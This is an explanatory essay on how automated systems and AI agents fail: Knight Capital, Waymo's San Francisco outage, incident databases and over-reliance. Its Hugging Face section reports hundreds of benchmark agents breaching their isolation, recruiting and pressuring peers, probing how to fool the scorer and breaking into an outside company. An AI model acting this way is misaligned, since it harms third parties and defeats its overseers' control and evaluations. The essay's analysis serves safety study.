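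The confirmation rule should also cover impacts that the software can't explain, because the Cruise car had misclassified this one. Many of those stops would be unnecessary. If one unexplained impact in 100 left a person under the car, the fleet would block a lane unnecessarily 99 times to prevent one dragging. That seems acceptable on a city street, but on a freeway at night a stationary car could cause a second crash. If the car catches fire, staying put may be the worst option for its passengers.

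An aircraft cannot simply stop in mid-air. Turning off MCAS left the Ethiopian crew with a badly adjusted stabilizer at high speed, and when the software of Amazon's MK30 drones stopped the propellers, the drones fell. A safe state in the air has to be one in which the pilot or the remaining automation can keep the aircraft flying.

Stopping the agent was fairly safe for Yue because each email was separate, and those it hadn't reached stayed where they were. Stopping an agent halfway through converting a database could leave some records in the old format and some in the new, with no program able to read both. Stopping an agent also may not stop the work it has started. According to OpenClaw's documentation, users should ask the agent to run a separate command to end background processes it has started.

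## When many agents fail together

One person can usually deal with one misbehaving agent, but when hundreds misbehave at once, there may not be enough people to deal with them all. In a common-cause failure, many agents fail together because they share a flaw, a supplier or a trigger. Copies of the same software are especially prone to this, because a situation that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too.

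### The same average with a different risk

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one agent fails each day, and ten or more fail on the same day only about once in 25,000 years. Now suppose instead that the agents fail only when a shared trigger occurs, such as a bad update, and that the trigger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring each day. The average is still one failure a day, but all 1,000 agents now fail on the same day about once every 1,000 days.

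A repair crew that can fix ten agents a day would almost never fall behind if agents failed independently, but it would need 100 days to recover if a shared trigger disabled 1,000 at once. Emergency services have the same weakness. A city can manage with a limited number of ambulances because most people need one at different times.

A shared trigger also makes a fleet look safer than it is. The chance that the trigger doesn't occur for a whole year is 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%, so the company could easily have a perfect record and not know about the danger. If the agents failed independently, the company would see about 365 failures in that year and could learn from them.

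Backups lose much of their value when they can fail for the same reason as the agent they back up. If an agent and its backup each fail on one day in 1,000, independently, both fail on the same day one time in a million. Reliability engineers often describe partial dependence with a beta factor, the share of a machine's failures that come from a cause it shares with its backup. With a beta factor of 10%, both fail on about one day in 10,000, 100 times as often. A backup that works differently, like the squat switches on Amazon's older drones, lowers the beta factor but usually costs more to build and maintain than a second copy.

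### Perrow's two conditions

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that small failures spread through systems with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that the parts interact in ways designers did not expect and operators cannot quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, which means that the process has no slack, so one step follows another before anyone can pause it or find a substitute.

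Perrow's examples show the difference between complexity and tight coupling. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a strange decision in one department can usually wait a few days. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow thought that serious accidents in such systems were bound to happen eventually, so he called them "normal" even though they are rare.

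The theory is a reason to be careful about adding safeguards, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Like Reason's and Leveson's theories, though, it is easier to apply after an accident than to test.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges without a person approving each one. On 1 August 2012, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes.

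The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the accident to an old function called Power Peg, which sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it in the software. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program, which left Power Peg unable to detect when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function.

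In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched it on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight SMARS servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with the reused setting started Power Peg on that server.

The attempted repair turned one faulty server into a common-cause failure. Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and incoming orders then started Power Peg on those too. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them, so other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

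Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw positions piling up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. If the positions grew at an even rate, an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted within about a second.

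The accident fits both of Perrow's conditions. The reused setting and the moved counter interacted in a way nobody had foreseen, and the orders went out faster than staff could diagnose them. But the SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the accident, which makes it look less inevitable than Perrow's theory suggests.

Perrow could reply that some other combination of failures would have hurt Knight later, and the firm's history partly supports him. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. The firm made changes aimed at that one problem but did not broadly review its protection against erroneous orders. A double-check would have caught the missed server, but an automatic limit would have been a better safeguard because it works whatever the cause of the erroneous orders.

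### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm before they proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer stood in the street.

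Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 Waymo cars operating in the outage area had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes, or about two per car, according to Waymo's own figures in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state's utilities commission. Some accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), misreport this as more than 1,500 stalled cars.

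In 96% of the stoppages, the car eventually drove on, but in about 64 somebody had to retrieve it. Waymo told KQED that its own crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two, but according to the city's records, first responders moved cars in at least four incidents.

A shared trigger can overwhelm remote staff. According to KQED, Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars in March 2026. If each request takes one minute, they can handle 70 a minute. If every car requests help once an hour at random times, about 50 requests arrive each minute and hardly any car waits. If the 829 cars in the outage area all request help at once, the last one waits about 12 minutes and may need help again at the next dark signal.

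Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. Waymo suspended it at 5:55 pm, but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, because suspending service doesn't clear the cars that are already stuck. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

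The power cut also increased demand for emergency services. Operators received 3,978 emergency calls, compared with a daily average of 2,785, and the fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, up from an average of 507. Most of the emergency calls had nothing to do with Waymo, but the cars got in the way when the city had less capacity than usual to deal with them.

A stalled Waymo delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes, according to the SFMTA. Another stood in the way of firefighters at the substation where the outage began, and they had to take time to move it. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. The SFMTA concedes that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage.

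Waymo has since given its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a check when police may be directing traffic by hand, which Waymo's cars have sometimes handled badly. Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require some proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test because it could damage both the traffic lights and the mobile network that carries the cars' requests.

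A robotaxi fleet can also stop without a city-wide emergency. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Nobody was hurt, but GDN Online reports that heavy traffic made some passengers reluctant to get out.

### The Hugging Face break-in

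The robotaxis in San Francisco failed together without influencing each other much, except by blocking the road. Software agents that can exchange messages can also lead one another into unwanted actions.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found an unapproved way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to take part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in was not one of the hacking tasks they were assigned.

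*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, wrote it after spending six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. The report first describes a flaw in the benchmark, which was that an estimated 30–40% of the target programs could not be broken into in the way the task required. Many agents therefore had an impossible task, and they looked for other ways to get a passing score.

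The agents soon worked out the answers that the automatic scorer expected. But they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers and fail any agent that had cheated, so much of their joint work went into finding out how it worked and how to fool it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched that check on. Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents broke in mainly to learn how to fool the scorer, and that stealing answers mattered less. An earlier report in The Decoder, based on OpenAI's first account, gave stealing solutions as the purpose. The later explanation seems better supported, since the agents already had a way to produce the answers.

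One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Other agents passed its work on, and in a random sample of 30 runs, nine agents had received assignments that led back to it. Some agents recruited others for experiments that would probably ruin the recruit's own task but produce information for the group. The recruiters sometimes pressured agents, for example by arguing that an agent had already lost its chance of a score and so had nothing more to lose.

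More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but also mentioned the value of the research to the group and a wish to help their "peers". One researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they treated messages from other agents as instructions, though nobody has confirmed this.

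About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal OpenAI model, so their failures shared a common cause. They also spread the behaviour to each other, which is closer to contagion. If each agent that joins brings in more than one other on average, participation grows until few agents remain to recruit. To separate the two explanations, engineers could give the same model the same impossible tasks with all communication blocked, and count how many agents attack an outside company on their own. They could then repeat the test with a single message proposing the attack and compare the counts. If the number barely changes, isolating the agents won't help much and the model itself needs work.

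OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models ran with reduced safeguards. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often agents sold to the public would do this, but stronger evidence about how a developer can lose track of its own agents. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the technical report dates the behaviour to May and treats the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the break-in.

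OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and this model accounted for the other 5% or so of the agents in the attack. They found errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them.

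### From accidents to catastrophe

Some people fear that accidents like these could grow into a catastrophe, meaning mass deaths or a long breakdown of vital services across a large region. The argument rests on four premises:

1. A small number of models and suppliers will run a large share of all agents, so one flaw or trigger can affect very many of them.
2. These agents will have wide authority, such as the power to move money or change live systems without approval.
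3. They will act faster than people can notice a problem and stop them.
4. Hospitals, power grids and other vital services will depend on them and be unable to work without them.

If all four hold for the same agents, a single trigger could disable many vital services at once, and the organisations that would normally help would have the same problem.

Agents that share a model could plausibly fail together. Waymo's recalls have covered thousands of cars at a time because the cars share software, and nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of one model. But a shared model doesn't guarantee a shared failure. A copy that schedules nurses has different instructions and permissions from a copy that writes code, and many triggers for failure would affect only one of them.

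Knight Capital shows that an automated system can already combine wide authority with speed. Its router could commit billions of dollars before staff understood what was happening. However, the router handled only a little over 1% of US share trading, and other firms kept trading. The Hugging Face attack was much slower. The agents began using the main message board on 8 July and the attack started on 11 July, so people would have had time to intervene if they had noticed. Speed is therefore less essential to the argument than it seems, because an agent that nobody is watching can do harm slowly.

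The fourth premise has the least support. San Francisco's ambulances lost time because they used the same streets as Waymo's cars, not because they depended on them. Firefighters and dispatchers could still do their jobs without robotaxis, which limited the harm.

The argument also depends on the damage outlasting the repair. Knight merged with another trading firm within a year, but the stock market kept operating. Hugging Face caught and contained the break-in before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In both cases, people outside the failing system could limit the harm because their own systems still worked. A trigger that also disabled those systems would be far more dangerous.

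### Whether institutions adapt in time

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden catastrophe. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They think this gives companies and regulators time to learn from smaller accidents. They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb failures that nobody prevented.

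San Francisco offers some support for this. Waymo changed its software and its response to outages after the power cut. A state law passed in 2024, before the power cut, required robotaxi companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds by July 2026.

Knight Capital fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less well. In 2010 the SEC adopted a rule that required brokers to have automatic controls against erroneous orders, and the rule had applied to Knight for about a year before the accident. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm satisfied it, so the institution had formally adapted, but nobody had made sure that the controls worked. Knight later settled for $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

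Warnings don't always lead to repairs. In June 2025, San Francisco's dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company. The same hotline failed again during a power cut six months later. People learn best from accidents that are frequent and small, but a trigger shared by many agents can produce years of good results followed by one very bad day. Drills can partly make up for the lack of small accidents if somebody has thought of the trigger.

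The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review published in February, puts the evidence somewhere between the two positions. It found that existing techniques could make agents fail less often, but not reliably enough for many high-stakes uses. It also judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control in a lasting way, though they were improving in relevant areas. The Hugging Face break-in five months later showed that hundreds of agents could cooperate on an unwanted action for days. That makes the judgement that they lacked the capabilities look less secure, but the attack ended and did not leave the agents beyond human control.

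The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, added societal resilience as a main area of research because preventing harm had proved insufficient. It says existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that much of the problem is ordinary safety work. But it also says that practices for managing groups of agents are still being researched, and that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI.

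This last trend could weaken the case for containment more than anything in the accidents. The investigators at OpenAI wrote that they could not have done their work in the time available without AI. If the people who repair a failure depend on the same model that caused it, they are no longer independent of the failing system. Using a different supplier's model for recovery would help, as would keeping some staff who can do the essential work by hand. A hospital could test its dependence by switching off its agents for a planned day. If it can still admit patients and give them the right medicines, the fourth premise is false for that hospital.

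## What incident records show, and what they cannot show

Much of the evidence about unwanted actions comes from incident records, collections of failures that users, journalists, researchers or companies have made public. These records are good evidence of what can go wrong but much weaker evidence of how often it does, because hardly anyone reports a task that an agent completed without trouble.

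### Counts and rates

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of chances to fail, such as tasks or miles. The denominator has to include the tasks or miles that went well. Suppose users have published 50 reports of one coding agent deleting files and 5 reports of another doing so. If the first agent has completed 100 million tasks and the second has completed 1 million, the first has 0.5 reports per million tasks and the second has 5, so the first looks more reliable despite having more reports.

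Comparing two agents by their incident reports assumes that users report the same share of failures for both. The expected number of reports is *N* × *f* × *r*, where *N* is the number of tasks, *f* is the chance that a task fails, and *r* is the chance that a failure becomes public. An incident database records only the product of the three. If use grows tenfold while the failure rate halves, reports rise fivefold. If journalists also lose interest and *r* falls by 80%, the number of reports stays the same.

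Tests avoid this problem because the testers know how many tasks they set. OpenAI ran Operator on 607 tasks, so it could calculate how often the agent failed to ask for confirmation. But testers also choose the tasks, so a rate from a test may not hold in everyday use.

### The 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, drew their 695 incidents from two public databases, the AIAAIC repository (2,249 records) and the AI Incident Database (1,505). They searched for the names of 98 agent products, for the tag "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". Removing duplicates left 950 candidates. They excluded 135 that didn't involve a real agent, 52 without an actual failure, and 68 in which the failure didn't arise between the agent and the people around it.

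Two of the researchers independently labelled 139 of the incidents and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.95 for the level of autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the 12 failure modes. The labels are therefore fairly consistent, but they can still be wrong if the news stories they are based on are wrong.

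An incident could have several labels, so the rows below add up to more than 695.

| Failure mode | What went wrong | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unclear agent role | People didn't know they were dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | Users couldn't tell where information came from | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | Users couldn't see what the agent was doing | 38 | 19 | 19 |
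| Insufficient control | Users couldn't easily pause or restrict it | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| Boundary violation | The agent did more than the user had delegated | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody noticed an error before it had effects | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | People saw the problem but had no time to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop it or take over didn't work | 42 | 25 | 17 |
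| No effective repair | Nobody could undo or correct the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | Behaviour moved away from its purpose over time | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | Old permissions carried over to new activities | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | Users came to depend on it emotionally or for judgement | 54 | 49 | 5 |

All 12 modes occurred at both levels of autonomy, but they took different forms. At low autonomy, Deloitte delivered an A$440,000 report to the Australian government with references that an AI system had made up, and an outside academic noticed only after publication. At high autonomy, an agent from the company Lovable wrote a login check with reversed logic, which let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. Unlike the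 report, which could mislead only people who relied on it, the login check exposed data without anyone taking a further step.

The finding that no failure mode is exclusive to one level of autonomy is weaker than it sounds, because the modes are broad and 453 of the 695 incidents involved low autonomy. Wang and colleagues concede that researchers who started with mostly autonomous agents might have divided the failures differently. The incidents also span 2016 to 2026, and the high-autonomy ones fall mostly in the later years, so some differences between the levels may come from differences between older and newer products.

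Some of the 695 incidents in the corpus involve chatbots such as Replika, whose failures consisted of what they wrote to users rather than actions they took in the world. The 242 high-autonomy incidents are closer to cases of agents taking such actions.

The search also missed relevant records. The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. If the same share held for all 2,775, the search missed about 228 incidents, roughly a quarter of the total. All 23 fit the existing failure modes, so the list of modes is probably more complete than the counts.

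The number of incidents missing from both databases is harder to estimate. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. One database had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, with six appearing in both. The ecologists' formula gives a total of about 53 (20 × 16 ÷ 6), while the databases together contained 30. This estimate is too low because the formula assumes that the databases collect incidents independently, but both rely on press reports and so tend to include the same famous cases. Wang and colleagues sensibly draw no conclusions about how common any failure is.

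### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. It requires a source and a supporting quotation for each record, and separates events that harmed somebody from demonstrations that harm was possible. Of these events, 285 were vulnerabilities or attacks that researchers had disclosed or demonstrated, and only five of those involved real harm. Another 110 were attacks or attempted attacks outside research.

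The remaining 92 were safety failures, meaning no attacker triggered them, and 87 of these caused real harm. The agent itself acted in 82 of the 92. Of those 82, 38 involved generative AI, and the other 44 apparently involved robots, vehicles or other physical machines. Harmless failures rarely become public, so these figures don't show that 95% of accidental failures cause harm.

The 92 cases do show a gap in testing. InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 test cases, contains only attacks, so an agent could get a perfect score on it and still delete a database by accident. Finding such gaps is one of the best uses of incident records, because a single well-documented case is enough to show that a test leaves something out.

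Among the registry's 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, the share with real harm was 8% for assistants, 8% for agents that needed approval, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. These figures do not by themselves show that autonomy causes harm, because the kinds of record differ greatly between the groups. The last two columns of the table below leave out researchers' disclosures and demonstrations.

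| Autonomy | All records | With real harm | Attacks in the wild and safety failures | With real harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 | 6 (86%) |
| Needs approval | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 | 2 (100%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 40 (24%) | 52 | 40 (77%) |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 32 (54%) | 33 | 30 (91%) |

Most of the pattern disappears in the last column. Researchers disclosed or demonstrated 76 of the 83 problems with assistants, and such work almost never harms anyone. More than half of the records about fully autonomous agents came from real attacks and accidents, which often become public because they did harm. There are good reasons to think autonomy may still increase the risk, but these shares can't show that it does. Showing that would require knowing how many agents of each kind were in use and how many tasks they completed.

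The share of records that involve real harm also depends on who publishes them, and can rise even if agents have not become more dangerous. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with real harm. Without that website, the share rises from 24% to 31%.

All five authors work for Anaconda, and they disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. That could have influenced which events they looked for and how they labelled them. A second reviewer checked every record but could see the first reviewer's labels, so there is no independent measure of how often the two agreed. However, the paper repeatedly warns against using its numbers to estimate risk, which would be unexpected if it were written to sell those products.

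### Crashes per mile

Driverless cars are a partial exception, because Waymo publishes its mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that US companies must report crashes of driverless cars but not the miles they drive. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often other companies' cars crash.

The latest peer-reviewed comparison appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a 2025 journal article by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work with Waymo. It covers 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver. The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and state mileage data for the same locations, vehicle types and road types. The researchers found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running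 Out*.

Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. The human figure allows for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to police, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be about 74%.

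Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide an independent check in *Rise of the machines*, although they too had to rely on Waymo's mileage data. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, and have submitted the study to a journal. They compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower.

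The result depends heavily on what counts as a crash. Waymo had reported 372 driverless crashes, or about 7.4 per million miles, which would make its cars look much worse than human drivers. But companies had to report even trivial contact, while human drivers often don't report crashes that cause real damage. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each description and counted only the crashes for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police, which left 64 of the 372.

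This test is subjective, but errors in it are unlikely to have reversed the result. Waymo would have matched the human rate only if about 203 of its crashes had counted. That would mean the researchers wrongly excluded 139 crashes, nearly half of those they left out.

The absence of deaths is less informative. At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes, so a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have none about a third of the time. The study's result for cyclists is also unclear, because Waymo had only three crashes involving them. That rate is 19% above the human rate, but the uncertainty ranges from 62% below the human rate to almost four times as high.

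Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes nobody was in the car to get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between human and driverless crashes. In Jang's sample, 28% of all driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 44% of those in which the car had passengers. If that ratio also held for Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 71% instead of 81%.

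Crashes per mile may not be the best measure for every purpose. Robotaxis drive empty to pick up their next passenger, while most people drive only where they want to go. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, its crash rate per mile with a passenger would be 2.56, which is 37% below the human rate instead of 68%. This rate is more relevant to a city deciding whether robotaxis should replace private cars, but calculating it requires the number of empty miles.

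These studies cover one company on city streets and exclude freeways. Quartz (2026) reports a similar criticism from analysts, that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Results also vary by city. Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer crashes than for human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was slightly higher than for human drivers, based on just two crashes. The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars crash less often than people on the streets they have served, but it doesn't extend to other companies or new kinds of road.

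### Fewer crashes but different errors

Computers don't drink, get drowsy or look at their phones, so a driverless car can avoid many of the crashes that people cause. The reduction varies widely by crash type. Waymo reports 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the human benchmark, a reduction of 96%. For rear-end crashes the reduction is only 48%, with 88 reported and 169 expected. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those in the benchmark.

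In most of these crashes, another driver probably hit the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues counted 13 two-vehicle crashes in which someone rear-ended a Waymo and two in which a Waymo rear-ended someone else. This may be because the cars rarely hit anyone, but they might also brake in ways that surprise the drivers behind them.

Jang finds no sign that abrupt braking distorts the comparison, because driverless cars in rear-end crashes were not stopped unusually often. This check seems too weak to settle the matter, since a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when the car behind hits it. Records of speed and braking in the seconds before each crash would be better evidence.

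Some errors barely affect the crash rate. Waymo cars entering closed freeway lanes led to recalls, but they hit nobody, so they added nothing to the number of crashes. The benchmark wouldn't have covered them because it excludes freeways. Even errors that cause injuries can be hard to see in an average. At the human rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have produced about 1,023 injury crashes, but the actual number was about 182. If a new kind of error that people hardly ever make had caused 50 more injury crashes, the reduction would still be 77%.

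A separate rate for each situation, such as wrong entries per closed lane encountered, would reveal such errors.

### What a usable record would contain

A usable record starts with exposure, meaning how often an agent had the chance to fail. For cars, this means miles driven, broken down by type of road and whether passengers were aboard. Tasks are a poor unit for software agents, since one task may be a single command and another a day's work. Counting consequential actions, such as deletions, payments and sent messages, would work better. The software around a model has to execute each of these actions, so the company running it could count them without recording what was in the files or messages. An outside auditor would still need to check the totals, because a company can lower its reported failure rate by overstating the number of actions.

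The record should also list the agent's permissions. Kumar and colleagues could not establish what access the agent's tools had in any of their 487 records, and 390 of the sources gave no information on whether a safeguard worked. An entry that states only that an agent deleted a database doesn't help anyone decide between an access token with fewer permissions and a better model. To show that restricting tokens helps, researchers would also need data on agents that had restricted tokens and caused no trouble.

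Near misses are errors that could have done harm but didn't, such as Operator's $13 internet plan, which Fowler caught himself. They are more common than accidents, so people can learn from them sooner. Pilots and others in US aviation have long reported safety problems voluntarily to NASA, although NASA warns that these reports can't show how often the problems occur. An agent's software could automatically log each time a user refuses an approval prompt or undoes an action. Dividing the refusals by the total number of prompts would then give a refusal rate. A refusal doesn't always mean the agent was wrong, but a sudden rise in the rate after an update would be worth investigating.

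Free-text descriptions are a poor substitute for fixed fields. Companies write the descriptions of their own crashes, and Jang used a language model to sort them. In 26 crashes, data on where the vehicles touched showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Companies named a police agency elsewhere in the form for 512 crashes, but left the police out of the description in at least 237 of them.

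Finally, incident records should show who could have intervened. Wang and colleagues note that neither of their databases records how many actions an agent took between the last human input and the harm, whether it had to stop for approval, or whether anyone could undo the result. The time available to react also matters. Closer monitoring can help when people have days, as before the Hugging Face attack, but not when they have nine seconds, as at PocketOS.

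## What over-reliance is, and how it is measured

Incident records rarely show how closely anyone was watching an agent before it failed. Most evidence about over-reliance therefore comes from experiments, in which researchers control when the system makes errors and count how often people notice.

### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

Over-reliance is depending on a system more than its reliability in the case at hand justifies. It is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that "an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. For example, an operator may trust a machine but not have time to switch it on, or may doubt it but use it anyway because she is overworked.

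Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Even well-calibrated trust can be too general. If a coding agent succeeds at 99% of small edits but only 60% of database changes, a user who trusts it equally with both will probably rely on it too much for database changes and check the small edits more than necessary. Trust can also adjust too little when the system changes, for example if it barely drops after an update that makes the agent much worse.

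In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, meaning over-reliance on it, from disuse, meaning neglect of automation that could help. (Their "misuse" does not refer to asking an agent to do harm.) They write that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers overlook how rare the danger is. Suppose an alarm detects 99% of fires and sounds falsely on 1% of days without a fire. If a fire breaks out on one day in 10,000, only about one alarm in 100 is real, and people will soon ignore the alarm.

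Automation bias and complacency often occur together. Complacency is watching a system too little because it has usually worked. Automation bias is following the system's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the system did not report it. Someone can be complacent without making an error, as long as nothing goes wrong. Someone who reads a gauge that contradicts the computer and believes the computer anyway can show automation bias without complacency. The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which Lee and See mention, probably involved both. Its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

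Accepting a wrong answer isn't over-reliance if the system is right 999 times in 1,000 and nothing suggests that this case is the exception. The Patriot crews of 2003, for example, had almost no outside information that could have corrected the system's label. Researchers often use a simpler definition. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI predictions and under-reliance as rejecting correct ones. Such cases are easy to count, but they include errors that nobody could have caught.

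*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also counts inappropriate delegation as over-reliance. This definition suits autonomous agents better because users delegate tasks before there is any output to accept or reject, as Geoffrey Fowler did when he left Operator alone with his saved credit cards.

Alberdi (2009) warns that the term "over-reliance" can mislead people about the causes of such errors. The term suggests that users have the wrong attitude, so organisations respond with training or new procedures, which don't address every cause. It is safer to use the term to describe behaviour than to explain it.

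### Two error rates

Measuring over-reliance requires both the share of wrong outputs that people accept and the share of correct outputs that they reject. Either share alone can mislead, because a person can bring the first to zero by rejecting everything or the second to zero by accepting everything.

Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 insurance claims and gets 950 right. A reviewer then accepts or rejects each decision.

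| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System is right | 931 | 19 | 950 |
| System is wrong | 45 | 5 | 50 |

The reviewer accepts 90% of the wrong outputs and rejects 2% of the right ones. The final decision is right in 936 of 1,000 cases (931 right outputs accepted and 5 wrong ones rejected), so accuracy with the reviewer is 93.6%, compared with 95% if every output were accepted.

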